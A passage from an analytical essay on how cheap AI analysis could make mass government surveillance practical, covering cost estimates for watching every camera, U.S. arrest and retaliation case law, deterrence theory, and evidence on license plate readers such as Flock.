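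Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument several times in 2026. In an Anthropic statement during a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of the company's models, he noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He said AI could assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Balkin had made the point about connecting records, and Amodei added that the work no longer needs many people.

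In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also thought it would probably be constitutional for the government to record everything people say to each other in public places, such as street corners. Until recently the government would have had trouble sorting through the recordings, but AI could transcribe and interpret them and work out how loyal most citizens were. He suggested that a powerful enough system could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

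That last suggestion is much more speculative than the rest. An official can check whether a car was outside a clinic, but has no record to check a guess about an opinion that someone has kept private. A government might act on the guess anyway. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote more generally of inferring the "innermost details" of citizens' lives from widely available information, and said that current civil liberties law was not written with that ability in mind.

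Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, applied the argument to dictatorships. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a March 2025 episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, he quoted a saying he said exists in both Russian and Chinese: "Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away." He said that even under autocracies, the size of the country had left people some space the state could not enter, and that AI could take it away.

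The saying slightly overstates how much distance protected people. Distance protected a village from the emperor, but not from the local magistrate or landlord, who lived nearby and knew everyone. It also didn't save Novgorod from Ivan IV. Buchanan's point holds best for a central government trying to find one dissatisfied person among millions.

In the same conversation, Klein said AI could also give governments more reason to collect data. When agencies have more data than they can analyze, another million records are of little use to them, but each new record becomes more valuable if AI can read everything. Buchanan agreed, and said this made it more important to have rules against collecting certain data, above all data on a country's own citizens.

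Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, took the argument furthest on Klein's program a year later. In the excerpts printed in New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026), he said that the government mostly ignores the data available on ordinary people because it lacks the millions of staff needed to study it. He said AI would provide an "infinitely scalable work force", and the government could then enforce every law to the letter. Ball's claim about staffing agrees with what the agencies said about themselves. His claim about enforcement needs another premise, because software that reads records does not make arrests, find witnesses or staff a courtroom.

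### What it would cost to watch every camera

In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon penalized Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that parts of mass surveillance were already legal and had been impractical only because of a lack of staff. He then estimated what it would cost to have AI process the images from every surveillance camera in the United States.

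Patel assumed 100 million cameras and a model that processed one frame from each every ten seconds. Models that accept images convert them into tokens too, and he assumed 1,000 tokens per frame, at $0.10 per million tokens. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which he rounded to $30 billion.

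If each human guard watched ten screens, covering 100 million cameras day and night would take about 55 million full-time guards, roughly a third of the American workforce. At $20 an hour, they would cost $1.75 trillion a year, about 56 times as much as Patel's system. That difference would easily meet Bankston and Soltani's threshold if a court applied their test to analysis as well as collection.

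Patel gave no sources for his figures, but his number of cameras is plausible. The research firm IHS Markit forecast in 2019 that the United States would have 85 million by 2021. The total cost is proportional to the number of cameras, so if there were half as many, it would be half as high.

Access to the cameras is a bigger difficulty. Most of them belong to shops, landlords and homeowners, and many store their footage on site. Patel's estimate covers interpreting the footage but not obtaining it. The government would have to buy access from millions of owners, or persuade or force them to give it, and some cameras would need new equipment. Cameras that public agencies already control, or that one company has already connected, would be far easier to use. Analyzing images from Flock's network of about 120,000 license plate readers in this way would cost $38 million a year, or $315 per reader.

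Sending and storing the frames would be cheap by comparison. If a compressed frame is 100 kilobytes, each camera would send about 80 kilobits a second, less than most music streams use. Storing each frame for 30 days would cost about $6 per camera a year at two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged. Storing continuous video for 30 days could cost 25 times as much, about $160 a year, or half the cost of the analysis.

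One frame every ten seconds would also miss a lot. In that time, a car moving at 30 miles an hour covers about 440 feet and could pass a camera unseen, or someone could put razor blades in a coat. At one frame per second, the cost rises to $315 billion. But simple software can discard frames in which nothing has changed, such as most of those showing an empty stairwell at night. If it discarded nine frames in ten, the cost at one frame every ten seconds would fall to about $3 billion.

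The price of $0.10 per million tokens was realistic for a small model. Google charged that much for input to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025. Patel left out the cost of the tokens the model writes, for which Google charged $0.40 per million. At that price, a description of 50 tokens per frame would add $63 per camera. A small model may be able to report that a man in a red jacket entered a shop, but it could not identify him without face recognition or some other record. A government that wanted better judgment would pay more for a stronger model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens in 2025, 30 times Patel's figure. People would also have to check false alarms caused by the model's errors.

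The table shows how far the total moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Cost per camera per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| 50 million cameras | $315 | $15.8 billion |
| One million cameras, all under public control | $315 | $315 million |
| Software discards nine frames in ten | $32 | $3.2 billion |
| Model writes 50 tokens about each frame | $378 | $37.8 billion |
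| One frame per second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| Model costing $3 per million tokens | $9,461 | $946 billion |

A government buying this much might not get the listed price either. The full system would process about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, 20 times the 1.3 quadrillion that Google reported in October 2025 as the monthly total for all its products. Unless the government built its own data centers or waited for the industry to grow, it would compete with every other customer for the same chips.

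Patel expected the cost to fall quickly because he thought a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, the system would cost about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and by 2030 watching the whole country might cost less than remodeling the White House. His rate is near the low end of what the research group Epoch AI found in 2025, when it estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But many of those declines began with expensive new models, and a model that already costs $0.10 per million tokens may have less room to get cheaper. If the price only halved each year, the system would still cost about $2 billion in 2030.

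Even if Patel is right about the price of AI, the other costs would not fall as fast, so his forecast is a better guide to the price of interpretation than to the price of the whole system. In his original estimate, storing a month of frames costs 2% as much as analyzing them. After two tenfold falls in the price of analysis, storage would cost twice as much as analysis, or about $600 million a year for all 100 million cameras. Getting access to the cameras could easily cost more than that.

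A government could do a lot of harm with much less. To find out who attended a march, it could analyze 12 hours of footage from each of 500 cameras near the route. This would cost $216 at Patel's prices. Analyzing one frame per second with the $3 model would cost about $65,000, less than the $70,560 that Bankston and Soltani estimated for following one person in one car for four weeks.

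## The view that watching is not policing

A government can list everyone who attended a march without jailing any of them. Several American judges and legal scholars have concluded that people should worry more about what the government does than about what it sees.

### Kerr and Posner

In *The National Surveillance State*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Orin Kerr agreed with Balkin that new technology creates problems for the law, but he did not think a new form of government had appeared. He wrote that a broad shift "away from human observation and towards computerization" had changed how people learn what others are doing, but he thought the government's goals had stayed the same. For example, a detective who wants to know who bought a crowbar now asks the card company instead of the shopkeeper.

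On this view, legislators and judges should adapt the rules to the technology, as the Supreme Court did for GPS trackers in *Jones*. Kerr expected these changes to win wider political support than a campaign against a new kind of state. *Why 2007 Is Not Like 1984* (Simmons, 2007) went further, arguing that new technologies had mostly increased privacy over 150 years, and that many invasive police tools were a response to this.

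But a government with the same goals can still act differently when monitoring gets cheaper. A tax agency that always wanted to check every return, but could afford to audit only one in 200, will treat taxpayers very differently once it can check them all. Kerr's argument also doesn't cover a government whose goals change.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended the NSA's warrantless monitoring of Americans a few days after the press revealed it. Posner (2005), in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, wrote that collection and processing by machines "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. Computers searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers, which kept people from reading most of it.

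Posner's later essay *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008) helps explain why it matters whether a human reads a message. Posner distinguished a pure interest in concealment, such as not wanting a stranger to see one naked, from an instrumental interest, the fear that someone will use the information. If only a computer has read a message, no person has seen or used it.

Posner accepted one objection as valid: officials who read what the computers picked out might use it to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He thought this danger was more remote than ever, because partisan politics and a competitive press had turned the American government into "a sieve". But the program he was defending had by then run in secret for four years, and *The New York Times* had held back its story for about a year. An official could have done a lot of damage before the leak came.

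Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, objected on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that Posner's reasoning would allow cameras in every home so long as only computers watched. Solove also pointed out that Posner had ruled in 2004 that disclosing medical records would invade patients' privacy even if nobody could identify them. That ruling is easier to reconcile with Posner's article than Solove suggests, because people rather than computers would have read the records.

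Language models are a bigger problem for Posner's argument. The computers he wrote about matched phone numbers and left the reading to people. A model can read the messages itself and give an official the names of the three club members who most dislike the mayor. The official learns their opinion of the mayor while seeing almost none of their private words. Software that automatically bars people from boarding planes can harm them without any official looking at their information at all.

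### Democracies with many cameras

Britain kept its cameras, DNA database and bulk interception, and people there could still criticize the government and vote it out. South Korea is another example. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials there traced infected people through phone locations, card payments and camera footage. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) recounts that the soldiers did not fire on the unarmed staff and politicians who pushed them back. The assembly voted the decree down within hours. Police in New York and Chicago monitor the streets through networks of thousands or tens of thousands of AI cameras, and neither city has carried out mass arrests of the mayor's opponents.

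These cases show that heavy monitoring need not lead to mass political arrests, but they can't show how much it raises the risk. Much of the monitoring also took place before software could cheaply interpret the data collected.

Britain has since become a less clear example. On one day in August 2025, police in London arrested more than 500 people, most of them for holding signs supporting Palestine Action, a protest group that the government had banned as a terrorist organization the month before. Defenders of surveillance could fairly answer that the police didn't need cameras to find them. The protesters sat in Parliament Square in front of reporters, and the police could arrest them because of the ban.

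### When evidence was never missing

Many everyday offenses are also easy to detect. In early 2024, nearly half of New York City's bus riders did not pay their fare, according to the transit agency. Drivers could see who walked past without paying. The city did not have enough officers to board the buses and write tickets, and perhaps lacked the will to send them. More cameras would not have changed that. People who smoke marijuana in a park or sleep in a doorway are equally easy to find.

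The argument is weaker where a fine is enough, because face recognition could identify the riders and the agency could mail them tickets. It doesn't apply to offenses that people hide, such as a false tax return or a drug deal arranged by text message. Investigators often lack evidence of these offenses, so cheap analysis would produce new cases.

### Regulating coercion instead of observation

People who hold this view conclude that police, jails, courts and public consent will stay scarce however cheap surveillance becomes. Even China, which analysts estimate has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras, still uses a great deal of human labor to control its population. On this view, the law should therefore restrict what officials do to people and leave officials freer to watch.

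Stuntz (1995) defended that conclusion on legal grounds in *Privacy's Problem and the Law of Criminal Procedure*, well before AI made watching cheap. He argued that courts had built the law of policing around protecting secrecy and so gave too little attention to force. Officers needed probable cause to turn over a stereo and read its serial number, but they could get a suspect's bank records and list of phone calls without it. If courts consistently protected people's interest in keeping information from the government, they would also have to question tax forms and workplace safety inspections. Stuntz proposed that courts focus on the police's power to use violence, which makes them more threatening than other officials.

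McGinnis and Molzberger (2014), in *A New Frontier*, added that machines could make policing fairer, because a search that follows fixed rules removes official discretion. But the rules cover only the search, and an officer who receives 10,000 matches still chooses which people to pursue.

### A thousand critics

That choice is the main weakness of the view. The limit on how many arrests police can make protects most people from full enforcement, but it does little to protect a small group that the government has singled out. A government that wants to silence 1,000 critics needs only 1,000 arrests, and American police make that many about every 70 minutes. At eight officer-hours per arrest, five officers could make them all in a year.

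Finding an offense for each critic used to be the expensive part. Suppose an investigator needs 100 hours to go through one person's messages, purchases and movements. Investigating 1,000 people would take 100,000 hours, or $5 million at $50 an hour. If each person's records come to ten million tokens, a model that costs $3 per million tokens could read them all for $30,000. Having an investigator spend two hours checking each result would add $100,000. Because American criminal law is so broad, the search would often find an offense.

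The errors that spoil a search of the whole population also matter less when a government starts with a list of critics, because it already has its suspects. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), AI can confirm a suspect's identity but is far less reliable at picking out dangerous strangers among millions.

Defenders of surveillance can point out that public sympathy makes well-known critics harder to arrest, but that sympathy protects a newspaper editor better than a nurse who posts complaints about the sheriff. Arresting a critic for a real offense, however trivial, is also easier to justify in public than openly arresting them for dissent.

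### *Atwater* and *Whren*

Two Supreme Court decisions leave American police largely free to work this way. One concerned Gail Atwater, the Texas driver jailed for a seat belt offense that carried a maximum fine of $50. In March 1997 she was driving her pickup truck through Lago Vista with her children, aged three and five, when Officer Bart Turek pulled her over and, by her account, yelled that she was going to jail. He handcuffed her and took her to the station, where she spent about an hour in a cell before a magistrate released her on a $310 bond.

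In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), a U.S. Supreme Court majority conceded that Officer Turek had inflicted "gratuitous humiliations" and that Atwater might well win if the justices considered only her case. But they wanted a rule that officers could apply on the street, where it is often hard to tell whether an offense carries jail time. They held that an officer may arrest a person if there is probable cause to believe that the person has committed even a very minor crime in the officer's presence.

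Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, joined by three other justices. She would have required officers to issue a citation for an offense punishable only by a fine, unless they could point to specific facts that justified an arrest. She warned that "unbounded discretion" invited abuse. The majority was reassured that unnecessary arrests for minor offenses were not widespread, so it relied partly on a practical constraint to keep a broad legal power in check.

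The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whren v. United States* (1996) dealt with officers' motives. In 1993, plainclothes vice officers in Washington, D.C., grew suspicious of a truck that waited more than 20 seconds at a stop sign. The truck then turned without signaling and sped off. The officers stopped it, supposedly to warn the driver about traffic violations, and saw bags of crack cocaine in the passenger's hands.

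The defendants in *Whren v. United States* argued that almost nobody can obey every traffic rule, so police who may stop anyone for a violation can stop nearly any driver they like. They asked the Court to consider whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given. The justices unanimously refused, holding that when police have probable cause, their real reason does not matter under the Fourth Amendment. People who believe that police stopped them because of their race must rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Cato Unbound's *Race, Traffic Stops, and Whren vs. United States* (2019) considers an officer who admits that he would not have stopped a driver of another race. Such a stop is a federal crime, but under *Whren* it does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

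Under these decisions, an officer can pick a person, wait for a violation and make an arrest. Waiting used to take up the officer's time. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that pervasive surveillance might produce probable cause against almost every resident of an area, at least for low-level offenses such as speeding or jaywalking. Police could then arrest almost anyone and search them, their car and, to a more limited extent, their home. A government could use that discretion against its political opponents.

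Tokson's argument needs some qualification. In *Atwater*, the officer saw the offense. Many states require a warrant to arrest someone for a minor offense committed out of the officer's presence, and watching recorded footage may not count as being present. A judge deciding whether to issue the warrant would consider probable cause but not the officer's motive. Some states treat speeding as a civil matter, and since 2023 California has barred police from stopping jaywalkers who are in no immediate danger. Search powers after an arrest have also narrowed. Since 2009 police have been able to search an arrested driver's car only if the driver can still reach into it or it may contain evidence of the offense, and since 2014 they have generally needed a warrant to search a phone.

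### Proving that an arrest was political

A person arrested for criticizing the government can sue for retaliation under the First Amendment. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that probable cause for the arrest generally defeats such a claim. It made an exception for offenses that police usually ignore. The Court's example was an outspoken critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at an intersection where jaywalking is common. The critic must produce objective evidence that police did not arrest other people for the same conduct.

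Sylvia Gonzalez, a 72-year-old council member in Castle Hills, Texas, tried to use this exception. She had helped organize a petition against the city manager, and after a council meeting the petition turned up in her binder. Police obtained a warrant for her arrest on a charge of tampering with a government record, and she spent a day in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. Her lawyers searched a decade of county records and found nobody charged for anything similar. A federal appeals court still rejected her suit because she had not identified anyone who had done the same thing without being arrested. In 2024, five years after her arrest, the Supreme Court ruled that this demand was too strict and sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether she could sue.

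Critics arrested by federal officers are worse off, because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue individual federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation.

A defendant can also ask a judge to dismiss charges as selective prosecution. The defendant must show that prosecutors spared other people in the same position and that they chose the defendant for a forbidden reason, such as race or speech. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing crack charges asked to see the prosecutors' records, citing a list of 24 similar cases from the previous year, all with black defendants. The Supreme Court ruled that the list did not entitle them even to the records, because it did not identify anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

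After the government restored draft registration in 1980, hundreds of thousands of men broke the law by not registering. At first the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or whom others reported, so the few it charged were outspoken opponents. One of them, David Wayte, had written to officials to say that he would not register. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld his prosecution because he had not shown that the government chose him for protesting.

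Better records could help defendants in such cases. A government able to identify every man who had not registered could no longer say that it had charged only those it knew about. A critic arrested for speeding could use a database of every speeding car to find other drivers who sped and were not arrested. But the police control the database, and after *Armstrong* a defendant may need much of that evidence before a court will order them to disclose it.

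This is a serious difficulty for Stuntz's proposal. A country that regulates coercion but not observation needs strong rules about coercion, and the Supreme Court has declined to make them for minor arrests. Legislatures could still adopt O'Connor's rule.

### What the next government inherits

Surveillance equipment may outlast good rules and restrained officials. According to a summary in Cato Unbound's *Antique Privacy* (2010), the writer Julian Sanchez argued that even a surveillance state free of abuse would not be good enough, because nobody can guarantee that only benign administrators will run it.

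The classic case is the Netherlands, where municipalities kept careful population registers for ordinary administration before the Second World War. The registers recorded religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used them to find Jews, and murdered about three quarters of the country's Jewish population. Historians give other reasons for that toll too, but the registers made the search much easier.

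A far milder example occurred recently in the United States, without an invasion. For years the Internal Revenue Service encouraged unauthorized immigrants to file tax returns and assured them it would keep their information confidential. In April 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let immigration authorities request addresses from tax records.

Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, took the other side in the 2010 debate. He wrote that society arms the police, even though some officers misuse their weapons, because it thinks the benefit of stopping crime outweighs the abuse. He wanted people to weigh data analysis the same way. He admitted that tools for finding terrorists could equally expose people's politics and purchases. But he thought governments would never give up the tools, so he favored better oversight over strict limits on data collection.

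Oversight works better against some abuses than others. In Costa Mesa, California, prosecutors accused a former police officer of using Flock's license plate system to find his mistress's car and those of her romantic interests. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law group, found 28 similar cases elsewhere, according to the R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity*. A supervisor can catch this kind of misuse by checking the search logs, but the logs are much less useful when the supervisor ordered the search.

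Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, suggests designing for that case from the start. Lawmakers would assume that officials will abuse any new surveillance power. They would allow a technology only if courts, legislatures and local communities provided overlapping checks on it and individuals had rights they could enforce. Those checks would apply even where a police chief had a good record.

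Defenders also argue that a would-be dictator doesn't need to inherit a surveillance system, since any government with enough money can buy cameras and software. That is true of the equipment, but a new government can't use it to find out who marched against it five years before it took office unless its predecessor kept the footage. If the predecessor deleted everything after 30 days, the new government would inherit only the last month of records.

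## The view that surer detection allows milder policing

Some defenders of police cameras expect them to make punishment milder. If offenders know that the police will probably catch them, a short sentence might deter as much crime as a long one does now. Police with good leads would also have less reason to pull drivers over on a hunch.

Lehman's *In Defense of Flock* begins with Jarico Anderson, a San Francisco rapper and convicted felon who said on a podcast that license plate readers had made criminal life inconvenient. A car with stolen plates sets off an alert, he said, and officers come looking for it. Lehman argues that cameras reduce crime by helping to put offenders in prison, which stops them from committing more crimes (incapacitation), and by deterring other people with a greater chance of arrest. He thinks cameras can make criminal justice "both fairer and less punitive—if we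 let them".

Speed cameras are the simplest example, because they replace a roadside stop with a fine in the mail. Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox (2026), in *Please don't let Flock turn you against police cameras*, writes that two brothers set some up in Paradise Valley, Arizona, in 1987, and traffic collisions fell by 42%. That is a before-and-after figure for one wealthy suburb. Galveston County, Texas, had tried cameras about a year earlier, but state law gave it no real way to enforce the tickets, and the cameras soon came down.

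### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). His potential offender weighs the gain from a crime against the risk of a penalty. If *Y* is the gain, *f* the penalty, *p* the probability of paying it and *U* the value the person places on each outcome, the crime is worth

*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*).

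For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, so only the product of probability and penalty matters. A 10% chance of 10 months in prison and a 50% chance of two months both have an expected penalty of one month, so they deter this person equally.

In Becker's model, a government can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Cheap detection weakens that argument for severity, but it does not explain why certainty would deter more than severity. In the model, that happens only if offenders like taking risks. A more natural explanation is that many offenders care little about the distant future. The tenth month of a sentence means little to someone thinking about this weekend, so a sentence five times as long is less than five times as frightening.

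Research on real offenders mostly supports the emphasis on certainty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that certain punishment deters crime than that severe punishment does. He added that the certainty of getting caught matters more than what a court does afterward.

Nagin's best evidence for deterrence came from visible police, since few people will break into a car in front of an officer. He found much less evidence that solving more crimes after the fact deters anyone, and a camera on a pole mostly helps police solve crimes after the fact. Cameras also can't deter offenders who don't know about them, a point the economist Jillian Carr makes about license plate readers in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*.

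One American probation program tried making punishment milder but more certain. In 2004 a judge in Hawaii began jailing probationers for a few days every time they failed or skipped a drug test. Previously, courts had overlooked many violations and then imposed long prison terms. In the program's first randomized trial, police arrested 21% of participants for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of ordinary probationers. But a later trial with more than 1,500 people at four mainland sites found no overall difference in new arrests.

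### Shorter sentences and more arrests

Even if a two-month sentence with a 50% chance of arrest deters exactly as well as a ten-month sentence with a 10% chance, it sends five times as many people to prison. Of 100 offenses, the old policy leads to 10 arrests and the new one to 50, and both result in a total of 100 months in prison.

Arrests will fall only if the number of offences drops below 20, because half of 20 is 10. In general, if the chance of arrest rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, arrests fall only if offending falls by more than 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, which is 80% here.

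The table starts from 100 offenses, 10 arrests and 100 months of prison, and then raises the chance of arrest to 50%.

| Offenses after the change | Arrests | Months of prison with 2-month sentences | Months of prison with 10-month sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| 80 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

If legislators cut sentences to two months, any fall in offending reduces the total time people spend in prison. If they leave sentences unchanged, total prison time rises unless the number of offenses drops below 20. With two-month sentences and 50 offenses, prison time halves but arrests rise from 10 to 25. Whether that is milder depends on how much harm an arrest does. Feeley's study of New Haven suggests that an arrest does a lot of harm, since most of the defendants he studied suffered more from the process than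 from the sentence.

When no penalty deters an offender, prison prevents his crimes only while he is locked up, so surer detection reduces them only if punishment does not become proportionally milder. Suppose such an offender steals one car a month whenever he is free. With a 10% chance of arrest for each theft and 10-month sentences, he spends on average 10 months free and then 10 months in prison. Over five years he steals 30 cars and police arrest him three times. With a 50% chance and two-month sentences, he still steals 30 cars, but police arrest him 15 times. If the chance is 50% and the sentence stays at 10 months, he steals only 10 cars but spends 50 of the 60 months in prison.

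The case for milder policing therefore needs a large deterrent effect, and it needs shorter sentences too.

### The early trials

The first studies of license plate readers tested units mounted on patrol cars. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Lum, Hibdon and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 high-crime places in two neighboring jurisdictions to receive patrols by cars with the readers. Officers drove through each place scanning plates, then parked and scanned passing traffic. The patrols had no detectable effect on car theft.

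*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2012) reports on a special police unit in Mesa that patrolled routes car thieves often used. According to the review *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, the researchers randomly assigned 45 routes to patrols with license plate readers, 45 to patrols that checked plates by hand and 27 to a control group, in an experiment that ran for 30 weeks. Officers with readers scanned about eight times as many plates as officers who checked by hand. They also found more stolen cars and made more arrests, but car theft did not fall on their routes. It fell on the routes where officers checked plates by hand, though only in the weeks after the patrols.

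Lehman's remark that early trials found a possible reduction in drug crime comes from a 2013 paper on the same experiment. According to Reason Foundation, drug crime fell on the reader routes after the patrols but rose by a similar amount on the manual routes, so it may have moved. Lehman did not mention this, or the fall in car theft on the routes without readers.

A later test used better-timed patrols, but its results were no clearer. Koper and colleagues (2022), in *Do License Plate Readers Enhance the Initial and Residual Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol?*, compared officers with and without license plate readers across 785 visits to 33 hot spots. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* classifies the study as rigorous and its effects as mixed.

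Lehman dismisses the early trials as small tests of old technology. The criticism is fair, because a camera on a pole records every passing car all day, while a patrol car visits for half an hour. But the Mesa trial still shows that police can detect far more stolen cars without deterring thieves.

### Buffalo, Charlotte and Atlantic City

In a 2017 study, Andrew Wheeler and Scott Phillips evaluated police roadblocks equipped with plate readers in Buffalo, New York. In a simple before-and-after comparison, violent crime near the roadblocks fell. When they adjusted for the seasons, both violent crime and other crime had risen. They called the results mixed, but Lehman cites only the reduction.

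Charlotte, North Carolina, installed a fixed network of nearly 100 license plate readers. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, measured how likely detectives were to close car theft and robbery cases, and how quickly. Detectives seemed to do better in the areas with the most readers. But after accounting for differences between the cases, the study found an improvement too small to distinguish from chance, and the number of readers in an area was almost unrelated to the number of cases solved. The city also used a real-time crime center and many ordinary cameras, which would have made any effect of the readers hard to isolate.

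Atlantic City, New Jersey, is a better place for a test because it is on an island, and police put license plate readers on every road in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Technology* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) compared crime trends before and after the expansion. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell, but violent crime as a whole did not. Police also solved a larger share of shootings, though the increase could have been due to chance. The main difficulty is that the city began a separate crime-fighting program in the same month, and the study had no comparison city.

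Lehman admits that none of these studies proves the cameras reduced crime. He also cites research on ordinary surveillance cameras abroad, which found that crime fell by about 19% in Medellín, 25% in Stockholm's subway stations and 20% in parts of Montevideo. A fourth study estimated that nearly tripling the number of cameras per person in China reduced crime by about 10%.

Techdirt's *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides Now Is The Time To Start Defending Flock* objects that the Chinese government controls its own crime figures, and that violence in Medellín was already falling. The first objection is reasonable. The second is weaker, because the Medellín study compared places that received cameras more or less at random. Reason Foundation makes a better objection. A visible camera may deter crime on a platform, but that doesn't show that a searchable database of car movements adds anything.

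### The 2026 working paper

The largest study, *Automated License Plate Readers, Vehicle Theft, and Clearance*, appeared in August 2026, within a week of Lehman's essay. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, examined 216 police agencies that first used Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023. They compared monthly crime in these agencies' jurisdictions with crime in places without the cameras. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the study.

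West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, a critique for the Institute for Justice, gives the main estimates for the first year:

- Vehicle thefts fell by 11%.
- The ratio of vehicle theft to other property crime fell by 5.2%.
- The rate at which police cleared vehicle thefts by arrest rose by 15.9%.
- Police recovered the typical recovered car 0.28 days sooner, or a little under seven hours, but recoveries of stolen cars as a whole did not improve.

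The networks were small, with a median of six cameras per agency in the first month and 23 after a year, so larger networks could have larger effects. Other property crime did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Mourtgos and Adams argued in City Journal that this is evidence that the cameras reduced car theft, since a general decline in crime would have reduced other thefts just as much. But if the first two estimates are comparable, other property crime fell by about 6%, and roughly half of the drop in car theft may reflect a general decline. The cameras may also have reduced other property crime by deterring some burglars who drive.

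The 11% figure depends on giving more weight to agencies with more car theft. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) reports that West found no significant change when all agencies counted equally or when larger populations counted for more. Flock says cameras help most where theft is worst. That may be true, but departments tend to buy cameras when theft is unusually high, and unusually high rates often fall on their own. West also found that thefts and arrests were already changing before the cameras arrived. Some cities may have been recovering at different times from the pandemic or from a social media craze for stealing Kias and Hyundais.

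Taken at face value, the estimates imply a slight rise in arrests. Police nationwide cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so 1,000 thefts led to about 82 arrests. If thefts fell to 890 and the clearance rate rose by 15.9%, to 9.5%, there would be about 85 arrests. For arrests to fall, thefts would have had to drop by more than 13.7%. The true result could favor Lehman's argument more, because clearances began rising three months before the cameras were switched on, and the cameras may have caused only part of the increase. It could also favor his argument less, because the other ways of averaging give results consistent with the cameras preventing no thefts, in which case arrests would rise by up to 16%.

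### Larger claims for the cameras

Some of Lehman's allies credit the cameras with much more than an 11% drop in one crime. The commentator Richard Hanania wrote that they probably explain the recent fall in American crime. He relied partly on Flock's estimate that its cameras help solve 700,000 crimes a year, about 10% of those reported. Flock based that estimate on 123 replies from police departments it had asked how many arrests they could attribute directly to its cameras. Police might have made some of those arrests without the cameras. Johnny Nhan, one of two academics who oversaw the work, said in 404 Media's *Researcher who oversaw Flock surveillance study now has concerns about it* that he would have done it very differently.

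San Francisco, where Lehman's essay begins, has about 500 Flock cameras. Rosalsky (2026), in *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?*, reported that car thefts fell by almost 59% and car break-ins by more than 82% between the first eight months of 2022 and the same months of 2026. Those declines are far larger than any study has found for license plate readers. But the comparison starts two years before the city began installing the cameras in 2024, and car theft has also fallen nationally.

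### Whether detection is the bottleneck

Police fail to make an arrest in more than nine car thefts out of ten, so detection could improve a great deal. But Mourtgos and Adams explain that a camera helps recover a stolen car only if four conditions hold: the owner has reported the theft, police have put the plate on a list of wanted cars, the car passes a working camera with its plate readable, and an officer is free to respond. If each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, police would have a chance to stop only 24% of stolen cars. Most recovered cars turn up another way, when someone finds them abandoned or crashed, or the owner tracks them down.

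Finding a stolen car is also easier than proving who stole it. The driver may have borrowed it from the thief, or the thief may have abandoned it.

The studies suggest that detection is one limit on arrests for car theft, but not the only one. More scanning in Mesa led to more arrests, and Mourtgos and Adams estimate that clearances rose after fixed cameras arrived. Even then, more than 90% of thefts would have gone without an arrest. Lum, Koper and colleagues, including Nagin, concluded in a 2025 review, *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, that the effect of plate readers depends heavily on how a police department uses them. By 2022, 93 agencies had agreed to join a larger test that should have helped to explain why, the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*. The institute lists the project as completed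 in June 2024 but lists no publications from it.

### Would policing become milder?

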